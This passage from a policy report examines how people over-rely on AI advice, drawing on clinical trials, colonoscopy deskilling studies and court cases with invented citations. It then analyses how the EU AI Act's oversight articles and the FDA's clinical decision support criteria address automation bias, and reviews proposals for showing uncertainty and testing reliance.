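Without a supporting citation, the physicians followed right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 8% of the time. With one, they followed right advice 77% of the time and wrong advice 65% of the time. They relied on the AI much more but were worse at telling when they should, as the gap between the two rates fell from 26 points to 12. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "legitimacy laundering" for cases where retrieved documents lend authority to a conclusion they do not justify. The causation may partly run the other way, because a physician who already found an answer convincing may have been quicker to decide that its sources supported it.

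The harm from wrong advice also depends on how often the AI gives it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Of those 120 readings, 12 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

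If each AI mistake lowered these pathologists' score on that case by 28 points, as may have happened with the physicians in Pakistan, an AI that is wrong 2.3% of the time would lower their average score by only about 0.6 points. The benefit of its right answers could easily outweigh that. But a pathologist who meets one mistake in about 44 readings has less reason to look for mistakes than a physician whose AI is wrong half the time.

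### Losing the skill to check

A doctor who has stopped practising a skill may no longer be able to tell when an AI is wrong. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, then switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

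The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centres. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, which is when they inspect the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that withdrawal time could significantly affect how many adenomas doctors find. If doctors were busier, they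 might have hurried and missed more.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies done with AI, compared with 28.4% of those done without it a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. If the only change had been that doctors became worse at working alone, one might expect the AI to make up for it. The AI may have made up for only part of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

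Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no clear loss of skill in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
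|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. They also gained, on average, about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

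The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear after doctors stop using AI. The studies also counted different things. The Norwegian figures leave out polyps smaller than 5 mm, and in Poland the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change. If the Polish doctors did become less attentive, they may mainly have missed small growths.

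*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study, the Polish one. That is too little to show that AI generally erodes skill, but the possibility matters for how researchers judge reliance. If the insurance examiner became worse at judging claims alone, she would be right less often when the AI was wrong, so she would do best to follow it more often. Her growing dependence could then look more appropriate even though she was losing the ability to catch the AI's mistakes.

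### Invented cases in court

Language models sometimes invent court cases, and people have cited them to judges. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiles Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of legal decisions involving such inventions. The barrister Matthew Lee reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that a separate British tracker had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by 28 October 2026.

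A senior prosecutor from the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, recently cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. Two judges called her explanation of how she had come to rely on it "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer generated during an internet search (quoted in guestposter, 2026, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*). If so, she may not have set out to consult an AI. A search engine that puts an AI answer among its results can lead people to rely on AI without deciding to.

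Most of the year's other British cases involved people without legal qualifications who were representing themselves, often in employment tribunals. They may not have known that an AI could invent a case, or where to look cases up. A prosecutor would know how to check a citation, and it takes little time. But people won't make even an easy check, like the one that helped people in the large mazes, if they see no reason to.

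A count of court filings found to contain citations invented by AI cannot give a failure rate, because nobody records how many filings were prepared with AI and had only real citations. A hundred such cases would be a rate of one in 100 if people had used AI for 10,000 filings, but one in 10,000 if they had used it for a million. The count also omits invented citations that a colleague caught before filing, and those that the other side and the judge both missed. It can rise because more people use AI, because judges check more carefully, or because AI gets worse.

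The trackers also give a skewed picture of which mistakes matter. An AI that misdescribes a real case may do as much damage as one that invents a case, but the mistake is harder to catch because an opponent has to read the judgment, not just search for the case. The reports are still good evidence that these failures happen to trained lawyers as well as members of the public, and they can suggest how the failures happen.

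### What a direct test can measure

Testers can measure an error rate by choosing the questions and marking every answer. Suppose they ask five chatbots the same 100 questions about where, when and how to vote, and 14% of the 500 answers are wrong. Two chatbots give 30 and 25 wrong answers, and the other three give 5 each.

A voter who trusted any chatbot to be right about six times in seven would then put too much trust in the first two and too little in the other three. The rates would also go out of date whenever a company changed its chatbot.

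Such a test measures the chatbots' answers, but a wrong answer about voting does harm only if someone acts on it. A voter who checks it with an election office loses a few minutes. To estimate the harm, researchers would also need to know how many people asked chatbots such questions and what they did with the answers.

### What people say about their trust

Surveys can show how many people say they use AI for a given purpose. Suppose 20% of adults tell a pollster they have used AI, or plan to, to learn about a candidate. A researcher could not combine that figure with the 14% error rate in the example above to estimate how many voters AI misled, because learning about a candidate is different from asking where to vote, and some of the 20% had only planned to use AI.

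Surveys are worse at showing how much people rely on an AI's answers. In Chen and colleagues' study, drivers' trust accounted for only about 10% of the variation in reliance. Lee and Moray had found a far stronger link, but they recorded what plant operators did. Chen and colleagues measured reliance using three levels of stated intention and counted dropouts as relying less, which probably made the link look weaker than it was.

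The link may also be weak because people sometimes use an AI they distrust when nobody else is available, as some of the graduate students did. Another reason is that surveys usually ask about trust in general, while a person has to decide whether to believe a particular answer. Someone who trusts a chatbot with recipes but not with drug doses might reasonably give it the same three out of five as someone who half-trusts it with everything.

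People also describe their own behaviour inaccurately. Participants in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment reported reading the AI's sources far more often than they clicked a link. An honest answer can still be too vague to help. Nearly everyone in Warren and colleagues' survey reported checking sometimes but not always, which could describe someone who checks nine answers in ten or one in a hundred.

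### Calibration debt

Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing mismatch between how much people rely on an AI and how much reliance is independently warranted. They argue that repeated good experiences raise reliance faster than they justify it, as speed and convenience replace checking. Severe errors may be too rare to bring reliance back down, so the mismatch may first become visible when one causes serious harm. They illustrate this with a schematic graph and present no data of their own.

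Checking an AI's work can be worthwhile even for someone who has never seen it make a serious error. Suppose a lawyer has asked an AI to summarise 200 cases. One summary in 500 contains a serious error, and only half of those errors are ever discovered. There is about an 82% chance that she has not seen any. If checking a summary takes five minutes and a missed error leads to 100 hours of extra work, each unchecked summary adds an average of 12 minutes of work. She should therefore check every one, although her experience so far probably gives her no reason to.

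But if an error would lose her only 20 hours, the average loss would be 2.4 minutes and she would be right not to check. Reliance that grows with a good record is therefore not always a debt. Showing that it is one requires knowing how often the AI fails and how much is lost when it does. Moray raised the same difficulty about operators who miss a rare fault.

The field studies support at most parts of the idea. Chen and colleagues' drivers came to trust their tool more while its perceived accuracy mattered less, as Kasneci and Kasneci would expect. But there is no evidence that they relied on it more, and its mistakes were frequent and mild rather than rare and severe. An earlier analysis of the same study found that on only 49% of the days they reported, drivers thought their earnings were close to the tool's estimate.

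The Polish doctors' results fit the idea if the fall came from leaving more of the searching to the AI, but nobody measured how much they relied on it. The Norwegian study found no lasting loss. The physicians in the diagnosis trials judged only a few cases, so those trials cannot show how reliance grows.

Even a public failure may not be enough to make people check AI output. Masnick (2026), in *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases*, describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, who cited nonexistent cases in a filing and then cited more in the corrected version. This may have been carelessness or haste as much as trust in AI. The case may also be unrepresentative, because lawyers who learned from a first mistake would be unlikely to make the news.

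To test the idea properly, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, record which answers they check, and measure how long any extra caution lasts after a serious error. The debt seems most likely to build up where people rarely find out that the AI was wrong. The trivia teams learned within a single tournament to choose between two AIs, but a doctor who misses an adenoma may not find out for years, if at all.

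## What European and American rules now require

People who never learn about an AI's mistakes cannot correct how much they rely on it, which is one reason for lawmakers to act before people start using it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets out what the makers of some AI systems must tell their customers and how people must be able to oversee those systems. It also lists automation bias among the things overseers should know about. In the United States, software that gives doctors recommendations can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can review the basis for the recommendations and the maker does not intend doctors to rely mainly on the software.

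Both laws could apply to a hospital tool that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 patients develop sepsis. The tool raises an alert for 160 of them and for 980 of the 9,800 patients who do not have it. About one in seven of the 1,140 alerts is correct.

### What buyers learn about accuracy

The AI Act's main rules on reliance cover only high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent safety assessment under other EU laws, such as those on medical devices. It can also be high-risk because it is used for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as education, credit scoring and asylum. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems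 on the EU market are high-risk. A general chatbot would not normally be high-risk, even if someone asks it about a hip operation.

The duties apply to providers, which develop a system and put it on the market, and to deployers, such as hospitals and banks, which use it under their own authority. Four articles matter most for reliance. The Commission publishes each as amended up to July 2026.

Under Article 15, providers must declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics they used to measure it, in its instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also describe the system's purpose and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change its accuracy. When appropriate, the instructions must also report how well the system works for particular groups of people. Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, urges providers to present this information clearly and without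 misleading statements.

How accurate a tool appears depends heavily on the metric its provider chooses. The sepsis tool classifies 8,980 of the 10,000 patients correctly, so its provider could truthfully declare it 90% accurate, but a tool that never raised an alert would be 98% accurate. The provider could instead declare that the tool catches 80% of sepsis cases, or that one in seven of its alerts is correct, which is the figure a nurse needs when deciding whether to believe an alert. Article 15 refers to "relevant" metrics, so a regulator could object if a provider gave only the 90% figure. The article does not list these metrics, but it tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy.

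The duty to describe circumstances that affect accuracy is also valuable, because the same tool would be right in only about one alert in 13 at a hospital where sepsis is half as common. A provider could easily foresee this, so the instructions should warn about it.

The Act is much less clear about the uncertainty of a single answer. None of the four articles contains the words "uncertainty", "confidence" or "calibration". Suppose the sepsis tool calculates a risk score for each patient. Of its 240 alerts with a high score, 96 (40%) are right. Of the other 900, only 64 (7%) are right. A nurse who could see the scores would know which patients to visit first. But the provider could declare the tool's overall accuracy and still show the same red light for every alert.

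The Act arguably requires the provider to show the scores anyway. Under Article 13, a system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, which is hard to do with an alert if they don't know whether it has a 40% or a 7% chance of being right. But the more specific duties to supply help with interpretation apply only "where applicable", so a provider could answer that its tool has no such feature. No court has had to choose between these readings, because the duties do not yet apply.

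An express duty to show confidence would be useful only if it also covered whether the figures are accurate. In Fregosi and colleagues' experiment, people solving logic puzzles followed confidence labels whether or not the labels were any good. Article 15 might already allow a regulator to require accurate figures, if the regulator treated calibration as a relevant accuracy metric for any system that displays its confidence.

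### What overseers must be able to do

The instructions go to the hospital, and the nurse who answers the alert may never see them. Article 14 deals with the people who oversee the system while it is in use. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable overseers to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
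- "remain aware" that they may rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override what it produces;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the sepsis tool, a built-in measure might be a screen that shows which readings set off the alert. The hospital's measure might be a rule that a doctor must examine the patient before giving any drugs.

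Being able to override an AI does not help people know when to override it. The insurance examiner already overrides her AI in a quarter of their disagreements, and she scores lower than she would if she never overrode it. The first and third items would be more useful to her, but how useful depends on how much information the provider gives her.

The Act prescribes a specific procedure in only one case. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. If each person missed 40% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 16%. But if both see the AI's answer first, they will probably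 tend to miss the same ones, so a second reviewer may add less protection than this.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor how the system works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must suspend its use if they have reason to think that, even when used as instructed, it may present a risk as the Act defines it. Beyond these duties, they can organise oversight as they like. The Act sets no limit on how many patients a nurse can have while overseeing the sepsis tool, although "necessary support" could reasonably include enough time to respond to it.

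### The case against an awareness duty

Legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find little explanation of why it names only automation bias. The term appeared in the Commission's first draft in April 2021. The European Parliament pointed to experiments on overreliance and worried that people would miss chances to refine their skills, but the final preamble does not include this reasoning.

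Their main objection is that the Act requires providers only to make people aware of automation bias, when the aim should be to reduce it. They see a considerable risk that providers will simply add a notice to the manual. The evidence suggests such a notice would do little. Training did not protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial from wrong advice, and the warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment did not lower people's trust in false answers. A lighter workload, however, can reduce automation bias without making anybody more aware of it, so the Act's wording may not cover it.

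Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, a notice is not enough and a provider has to show that its measures work. This is a sensible reading of the article as a whole, though it bases a demanding duty on a mild phrase.

Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the parties that should bear it. Psychologists have linked automation bias to the design of the screen, but also to workload, tiredness, training, the difficulty of the task, and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The provider of the sepsis tool controls the screen and the instructions, but only the hospital can hire another nurse for the ward. Article 26, which sets out the hospital's duties, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles can be read together, so that "necessary" training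 and support include whatever helps staff resist the bias. A hospital manager who reads only Article 26 could easily miss this.

Breaches would also be hard to prove. One bad decision would not be enough evidence, because a doctor who treats a patient after a false alert may have had other reasons to suspect sepsis. Repeating the decisions under experimental conditions would usually be too slow and expensive for a court case. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who examine the logs and the conditions people worked in. If a bank employee approved 400 AI recommendations in a row, each within four seconds of opening the file, an expert could reasonably conclude that the employee had not read the files.

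Even then, the expert would not have shown that the employee relied on the AI too much. The insurance examiner would do best to follow her third AI every time, so a perfect overseer of that system and a careless one could have identical acceptance records. Someone would have to see how each handled a wrong answer to tell them apart. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the best standard might be to test each oversight arrangement in this way, but doubt that lawmakers will want to impose the cost. Such tests need not always be prohibitively expensive, since the two trials with AI-trained physicians did something similar with fewer than 75 participants each. Repeating such a trial for every product in every hospital would be much more expensive.

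Some decisions have no agreed right answer. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer and colleagues, an AI chooses candidates for job interviews. Its provider considers the results fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The AI picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the result fails the provider's test. But the person overseeing the AI may judge the selection fair, and European discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed percentage. If she accepts the AI's list, it is unclear whether she has shown automation bias or used her judgment.

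Another gap is that providers decide for themselves whether a system used for a purpose in Annex III is exempt from the high-risk category, and therefore from Article 14. A system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a system meant only to support a decision can still sway it through automation bias. A provider could therefore avoid the duty to address this bias by assuming that it will not occur. Laux and Ruschemeier want providers to consider the safeguards in Article 14 before claiming the exemption.

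The problem also arises under data protection law, which already applies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether an automated score had been decisive for the outcome, even though a person could formally decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a bank could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules, warn its staff about automation bias, and still be making automated decisions because its staff follow the score. In this respect, data protection law comes closer than the AI Act to judging what people do with an AI's output.

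### The case for cautious wording

A duty to reduce automation bias could have worse effects than a duty to explain it, because the easiest way to stop people accepting an AI's wrong answers is to make them distrust all its answers. In the experiment with photographs of meals, forcing people to reflect made them reject more wrong advice but also more good advice. A regulator who counted only how often people accepted wrong advice would have judged this a success.

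Laux and Ruschemeier see this danger even in the present text, because providers might protect themselves by expressing more doubt about their systems than is justified. That would harm hospitals and the patients whose doctors ignored correct alerts. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some human error in order to keep decisions in human hands. If so, lawmakers made a choice about who should decide, and evidence about accuracy alone cannot show that this choice is wrong.

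The science was also too unsettled to support a specific remedy. A law drafted in 2021 could easily have required an explanation with every recommendation. Because explanations often lead people to accept bad advice as well as good, this requirement might have increased overreliance in many products, and changing it would have taken years. A general duty to make oversight effective can accommodate new findings without an amendment.

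The awareness duty is one of five items that together describe a person who knows what the system can do, understands its output and is free to reject it. The deployer must then choose someone competent and support them. This division of work makes sense because the provider knows most about the system and the deployer knows most about the ward.

This defence explains well why the Act prescribes no particular display. It explains less convincingly why the four articles do not expressly require anyone to measure whether overseers catch the system's mistakes, since uncertainty about which measures work is a reason to test them. Laux and Ruschemeier would fill part of the gap with technical standards that require providers, and ideally deployers, to keep up with research on how people work with AI. The requirement would also cover other biases, such as algorithm aversion, so that a provider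 could not comply by replacing one error with the opposite one.

### When the European duties begin

None of the four articles binds anyone yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For the purposes listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For products such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. The Future of Life Institute's list of the amendments, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the wording of Articles 13, 14, 15 and 26 did not change.

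Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the high-risk rules do not apply to a system on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus clarifies that this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, as long as the first was lawfully on sale before that date. If the provider of the sepsis tool sells one copy in July 2028, a private hospital could buy the same tool in 2031 without these duties applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

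This exemption gives providers a reason to leave old designs unchanged, but AI products change often, so many will probably lose it. How many do will depend on what counts as a significant change. Replacing the model behind the alerts would seem to count, since the new model's accuracy could differ from what staff have learned to expect.

For medical devices, the duties themselves may also shrink. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit specific requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, and requires it to adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. This power covers Articles 13, 14 and 15 but not Article 26, so the hospital's duty to provide competent overseers would remain. The limits must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. It will matter whether the Commission judges equivalence by the wording of the rules or by how well they prevent overreliance.

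The EU gave the late arrival of technical standards as a main reason for the delay. Providers who follow an official European standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, so for many companies the standards will matter more than the articles of the law. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards, and it amended the request in June 2025. The *Accuracy guideline*, a non-binding interim guide for companies from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, listed the standard on accuracy and robustness as still under development.

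The law firm Paul, Weiss reported in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* that the Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still in draft when the Omnibus appeared in July 2026. An earlier part of that work, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), has a section on how human involvement affects a system's classification, where Laux and Ruschemeier found a gap. The Commission must also write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26. Those guidelines could settle whether a provider has to show the uncertainty of individual answers.

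Article 4 already applies to AI systems of every risk level. Since February 2025, it has required providers and deployers to address their staff's AI literacy. At first, they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The Omnibus instead requires them to take measures that support its development, and says they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Lawmakers made the change mainly because companies, especially small ones, had found the original duty burdensome.

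The new duty is weaker, since a company could probably meet it with a short course, even if its staff soon forgot it. But the trial in Pakistan showed that the evidence that general training prevents overreliance was never strong. Losing training in practical knowledge, such as which kinds of question a particular system gets wrong, may matter more. Article 4 also covers only people who work for a provider or deployer or act on its behalf, so it doesn't require training for someone using a chatbot at home.

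### The American test: reviewing the reasons

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In December 2016 Congress excluded certain kinds of software from the definition of a device. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance is meant to clarify which software that supports clinical decisions falls outside it. Software must meet all four of these criteria to be excluded:

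1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a device that tests samples such as blood, or a pattern or signal from equipment that acquires signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
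4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it counts as a device, so the FDA's device rules can apply to it. Software that meets all four is exempt from the agency's requirements before and after it goes on sale, as the law firm Haynes Boone explains in *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Tools for patients and their carers generally remain devices, according to a summary by the CITI Program, which offers research training. This fits the fourth criterion, because most patients could not judge the reasons for a diagnosis even if they saw them.

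The fourth criterion addresses automation bias, although none of the criteria mention the term. It is based on the assumption that a doctor who can examine the reasons for a recommendation will use her own judgment. If she cannot, she has to take the recommendation on trust, and the FDA should check that it deserves that trust. The law therefore allows heavy reliance on software but makes it a reason for an outside body to examine the product, much as Manzini and colleagues wanted outside evidence to support users' trust in AI assistants.

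To review the basis of a sepsis alert with a score of 82 out of 100, a doctor would need to know which readings raised the score, whether any were old or missing, and how the software combined them. She would also need to know which patients the maker had tested it on, since a tool developed on adults might be wrong about newborns. The most helpful information would be the share of similar alerts that turned out to be right. The fourth criterion concerns the reasons for an alert and does not expressly require the software to show this share, though one can argue, as in Europe, that the maker should provide it.

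Whether a doctor can review a recommendation also depends on how much time she has. If she is planning treatment to prevent heart disease over the next ten years, she can study the reasons for a recommendation and check them against a guideline. If a sepsis alert tells her to act within minutes, she may not have time to review anything. It would then be hard for the maker to argue that it did not intend her to rely mainly on the alert, even if the alert came with a complete explanation.

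The criterion has two weaknesses. First, it concerns what the maker intends and enables, rather than what doctors do. A hospital can buy software that allows careful review and then give its staff no time for it. Second, visible reasons can increase reliance on bad advice, as supporting citations seemed to do in the study of 46 physicians. A chatbot that linked every recommendation to a medical paper might therefore look easy to review and still mislead doctors more often. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a better test is whether the reasons make a wrong answer much quicker to spot.

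An AI model's answer may also have no basis that a doctor could review. Software that adds up points for fever, heart rate and blood pressure can show its whole calculation. A neural network trained on a million records can list the readings that influenced it most, but the list does not fully explain its answer. If regulators accepted such a list, the most opaque systems could escape regulation with a partial explanation, but if they required the full calculation, most modern AI systems could not be exempt, including some that are more accurate than the simple points system.

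### What changed in January 2026

The FDA first issued final guidance on the four criteria in 2022. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the guidance added conditions Congress had not put in the law and so held back useful software. The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026.

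Law firms have described the size of the change differently. Haynes Boone writes that the framework remains intact, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, but Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift. This is partly because Sheppard Mullin considers everything the FDA did that week, including issuing new guidance on wellness products and, on 7 January, withdrawing separate guidance from 2017 on how to evaluate medical software clinically.

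The guidance can affect which products the FDA pursues, but it cannot change the four criteria. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes that FDA guidance creates no legally enforceable responsibilities and only describes the agency's current thinking. The statute still requires that doctors be able to review the basis for a recommendation, whatever the guidance says about automation bias. But a company deciding whether to seek FDA approval will consider the agency's thinking carefully, so more lenient guidance could lead to more unreviewed software in hospitals without any change in the law.

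### The sepsis tool under both laws

In the United States, whether the sepsis tool counts as a device depends heavily on how it works. If it analyses the continuous signal from a bedside heart monitor, it fails the first criterion and is a device, even if its alerts are fully explained. If it uses only temperatures, blood pressures and test results from the patient's record, it may meet the first three criteria. It could then fall outside the device rules if doctors have both the information and the time to review its alerts, which rules out a tool that only shows a red light without explanation.

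In the European Union, the tool would still be high-risk even if it explained its alerts. It would almost certainly need an independent assessment as a medical device, because a wrong or missed alert could seriously harm a patient. The high-risk duties would then apply to a new tool from 2 August 2028, subject to any limits the Commission sets for medical devices.

| | European Union | United States, if the tool meets all four criteria |
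|---|---|---|
| Declare accuracy | Yes, in the instructions | No device rule requires it |
| Let staff understand an alert | Yes, by enabling correct interpretation | Yes, by enabling review of its basis |
| Show how likely each alert is to be right | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| Tell staff about automation bias | Yes | Not in the criteria |
| Assign trained overseers | Yes, the hospital must | Not in the criteria |

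The European rules would give the hospital more information, but they would take effect later, and a tool already on sale could avoid them if it stayed unchanged. The American test already applies, so makers have a reason to show how their software reaches its recommendations. That incentive is weaker for a tool that would count as a device anyway, such as one that reads the heart monitor.

Under either law, the provider could meet the express requirements without telling the nurse that one alert has a 40% chance of being right and another only 7%. She would have to treat each as having a one-in-seven chance. If she responded to 240 of the 1,140 alerts at random, she would expect to find about 34 patients with sepsis, compared with 96 if she could see the scores and chose the 240 highest.

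## Proposals for regulating how AI presents itself

Lawmakers could require providers to show the nurse how likely each alert is to be right. Researchers have proposed this and several other changes to what AI systems show people, how companies test them and how institutions use them. Most of the proposals are addressed to developers or institutions rather than lawmakers, so to make them compulsory, lawmakers would also have to decide who checks compliance and what counts as a pass.

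### Showing uncertainty in a tested form

Kasneci and Kasneci want high-stakes systems to display uncertainty "in structured rather than cosmetic form", and to show the exact passages behind a claim and any conflicts between sources. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu of Microsoft (2024), reviews about 50 papers and advises designers to test such measures in context, because they can increase overreliance. A law that combined these ideas would require a provider to estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong, show users the estimate, and demonstrate that the display improves its intended users' decisions.

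Two experiments in the Microsoft review show why the testing matters. When people researched cars with a language model, highlighting words the model had assigned a low probability more than doubled their accuracy, especially where the model was wrong. Programmers completing code got no significant benefit from the same highlighting, but they worked faster and wrote better code when the highlights marked the parts they would probably need to edit. A law that required highlighting improbable words would therefore not have significantly helped these programmers.

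A regulator would also have to specify how often the AI is wrong during the test, because otherwise a provider could pass with a display that makes its customers' decisions worse. Suppose users accept 95% of right answers and reject 40% of wrong ones. With a new display, they accept 90% of right answers and reject 60% of wrong ones. If half the test answers are wrong, the display raises the share of good decisions from 67.5% to 75%. But if the real product is wrong only 10% of the time, the same display lowers that share from 89.5% to 87%.

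Some providers could fairly object that they have no accurate measure of uncertainty to show. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that uncertainty is harder to compute reliably for language models than for earlier predictive systems. An inaccurate figure may be worse than none, since people may follow it anyway. Regulators could require providers to display uncertainty only where they have compared their figures with outcomes, and otherwise to give users an easy way to check answers. Providers would then have a reason to avoid making the comparison, so the law would also have to require the comparison for high-stakes uses.

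### Testing how people rely on a system

Ibrahim and colleagues want overreliance to become a central subject of AI research. Their team of 17 includes people from OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They call for better measurement of overreliance but do not propose requiring it by law. They argue that regulators cannot enforce rules on overreliance without precise ways to measure it.

If the law required such tests, a provider would need to study users before and after release. Before release, it would give typical users a mix of correct and deliberately wrong answers and record how often they followed each. After release, it would track how often users opened sources and how much of the AI's drafts they kept. When users had asked for advice, it might ask them days or weeks later whether they had achieved what they wanted. Studying users after release could detect reliance that grows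 over months of good service, which an hour-long experiment would miss.

The first study need not be very expensive. Suppose 40% of users follow a planted wrong answer, and the provider wants to know whether a new display reduces this to 30%. If each person sees one planted error, a study with about 350 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with millions of users could easily pay for this study, but a small maker of hospital software might struggle to recruit 700 nurses.

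To show how common the problem is, Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models classify 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, covering 2015 to 2025. They counted an incident as overreliance only if all three models agreed. These incidents grew in number as AI spread and remained a substantial share of all reported incidents. Like the counts of invented court cases, these figures cannot give a failure rate.

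Their way of judging reliance on open-ended questions also needs care. They suggest that a person who uses the AI and doesn't get the outcome he or she wanted has overrelied on it, but this counts bad luck as overreliance. A regulator could largely avoid this problem by comparing average outcomes for many users of two versions of a product, without labelling any single decision as overreliance.

Developers may object that better models will solve the problem before any law takes effect. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that mistakes become harder to spot as AI output becomes more convincing, and that people will still have to oversee AI for legal and social reasons. Their reply is only partly persuasive, because better models could still reduce the number of missed errors. If errors became ten times rarer and people caught 30% of them instead of 60%, they would miss fewer than a fifth as many.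 The case for compulsory testing is strongest where one missed error can do great harm.

### Putting current research into technical standards

Laux and Ruschemeier propose tying the AI Act's technical standards to the latest research on automation bias. A standard could do this by requiring companies to test each oversight arrangement, or by giving them a cheaper checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists had verified.

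For the sepsis tool, a checklist might cover how many patients each nurse has, how many alerts arrive in a shift and whether the screen shows the readings behind each one. Laux and Ruschemeier also describe American efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in courts, such as building reminders into the software that people use at work, slowing decisions down and keeping records that may reveal a pattern. But automation bias is mainly a problem of attention, so remedies for social prejudice may not work as well against it.

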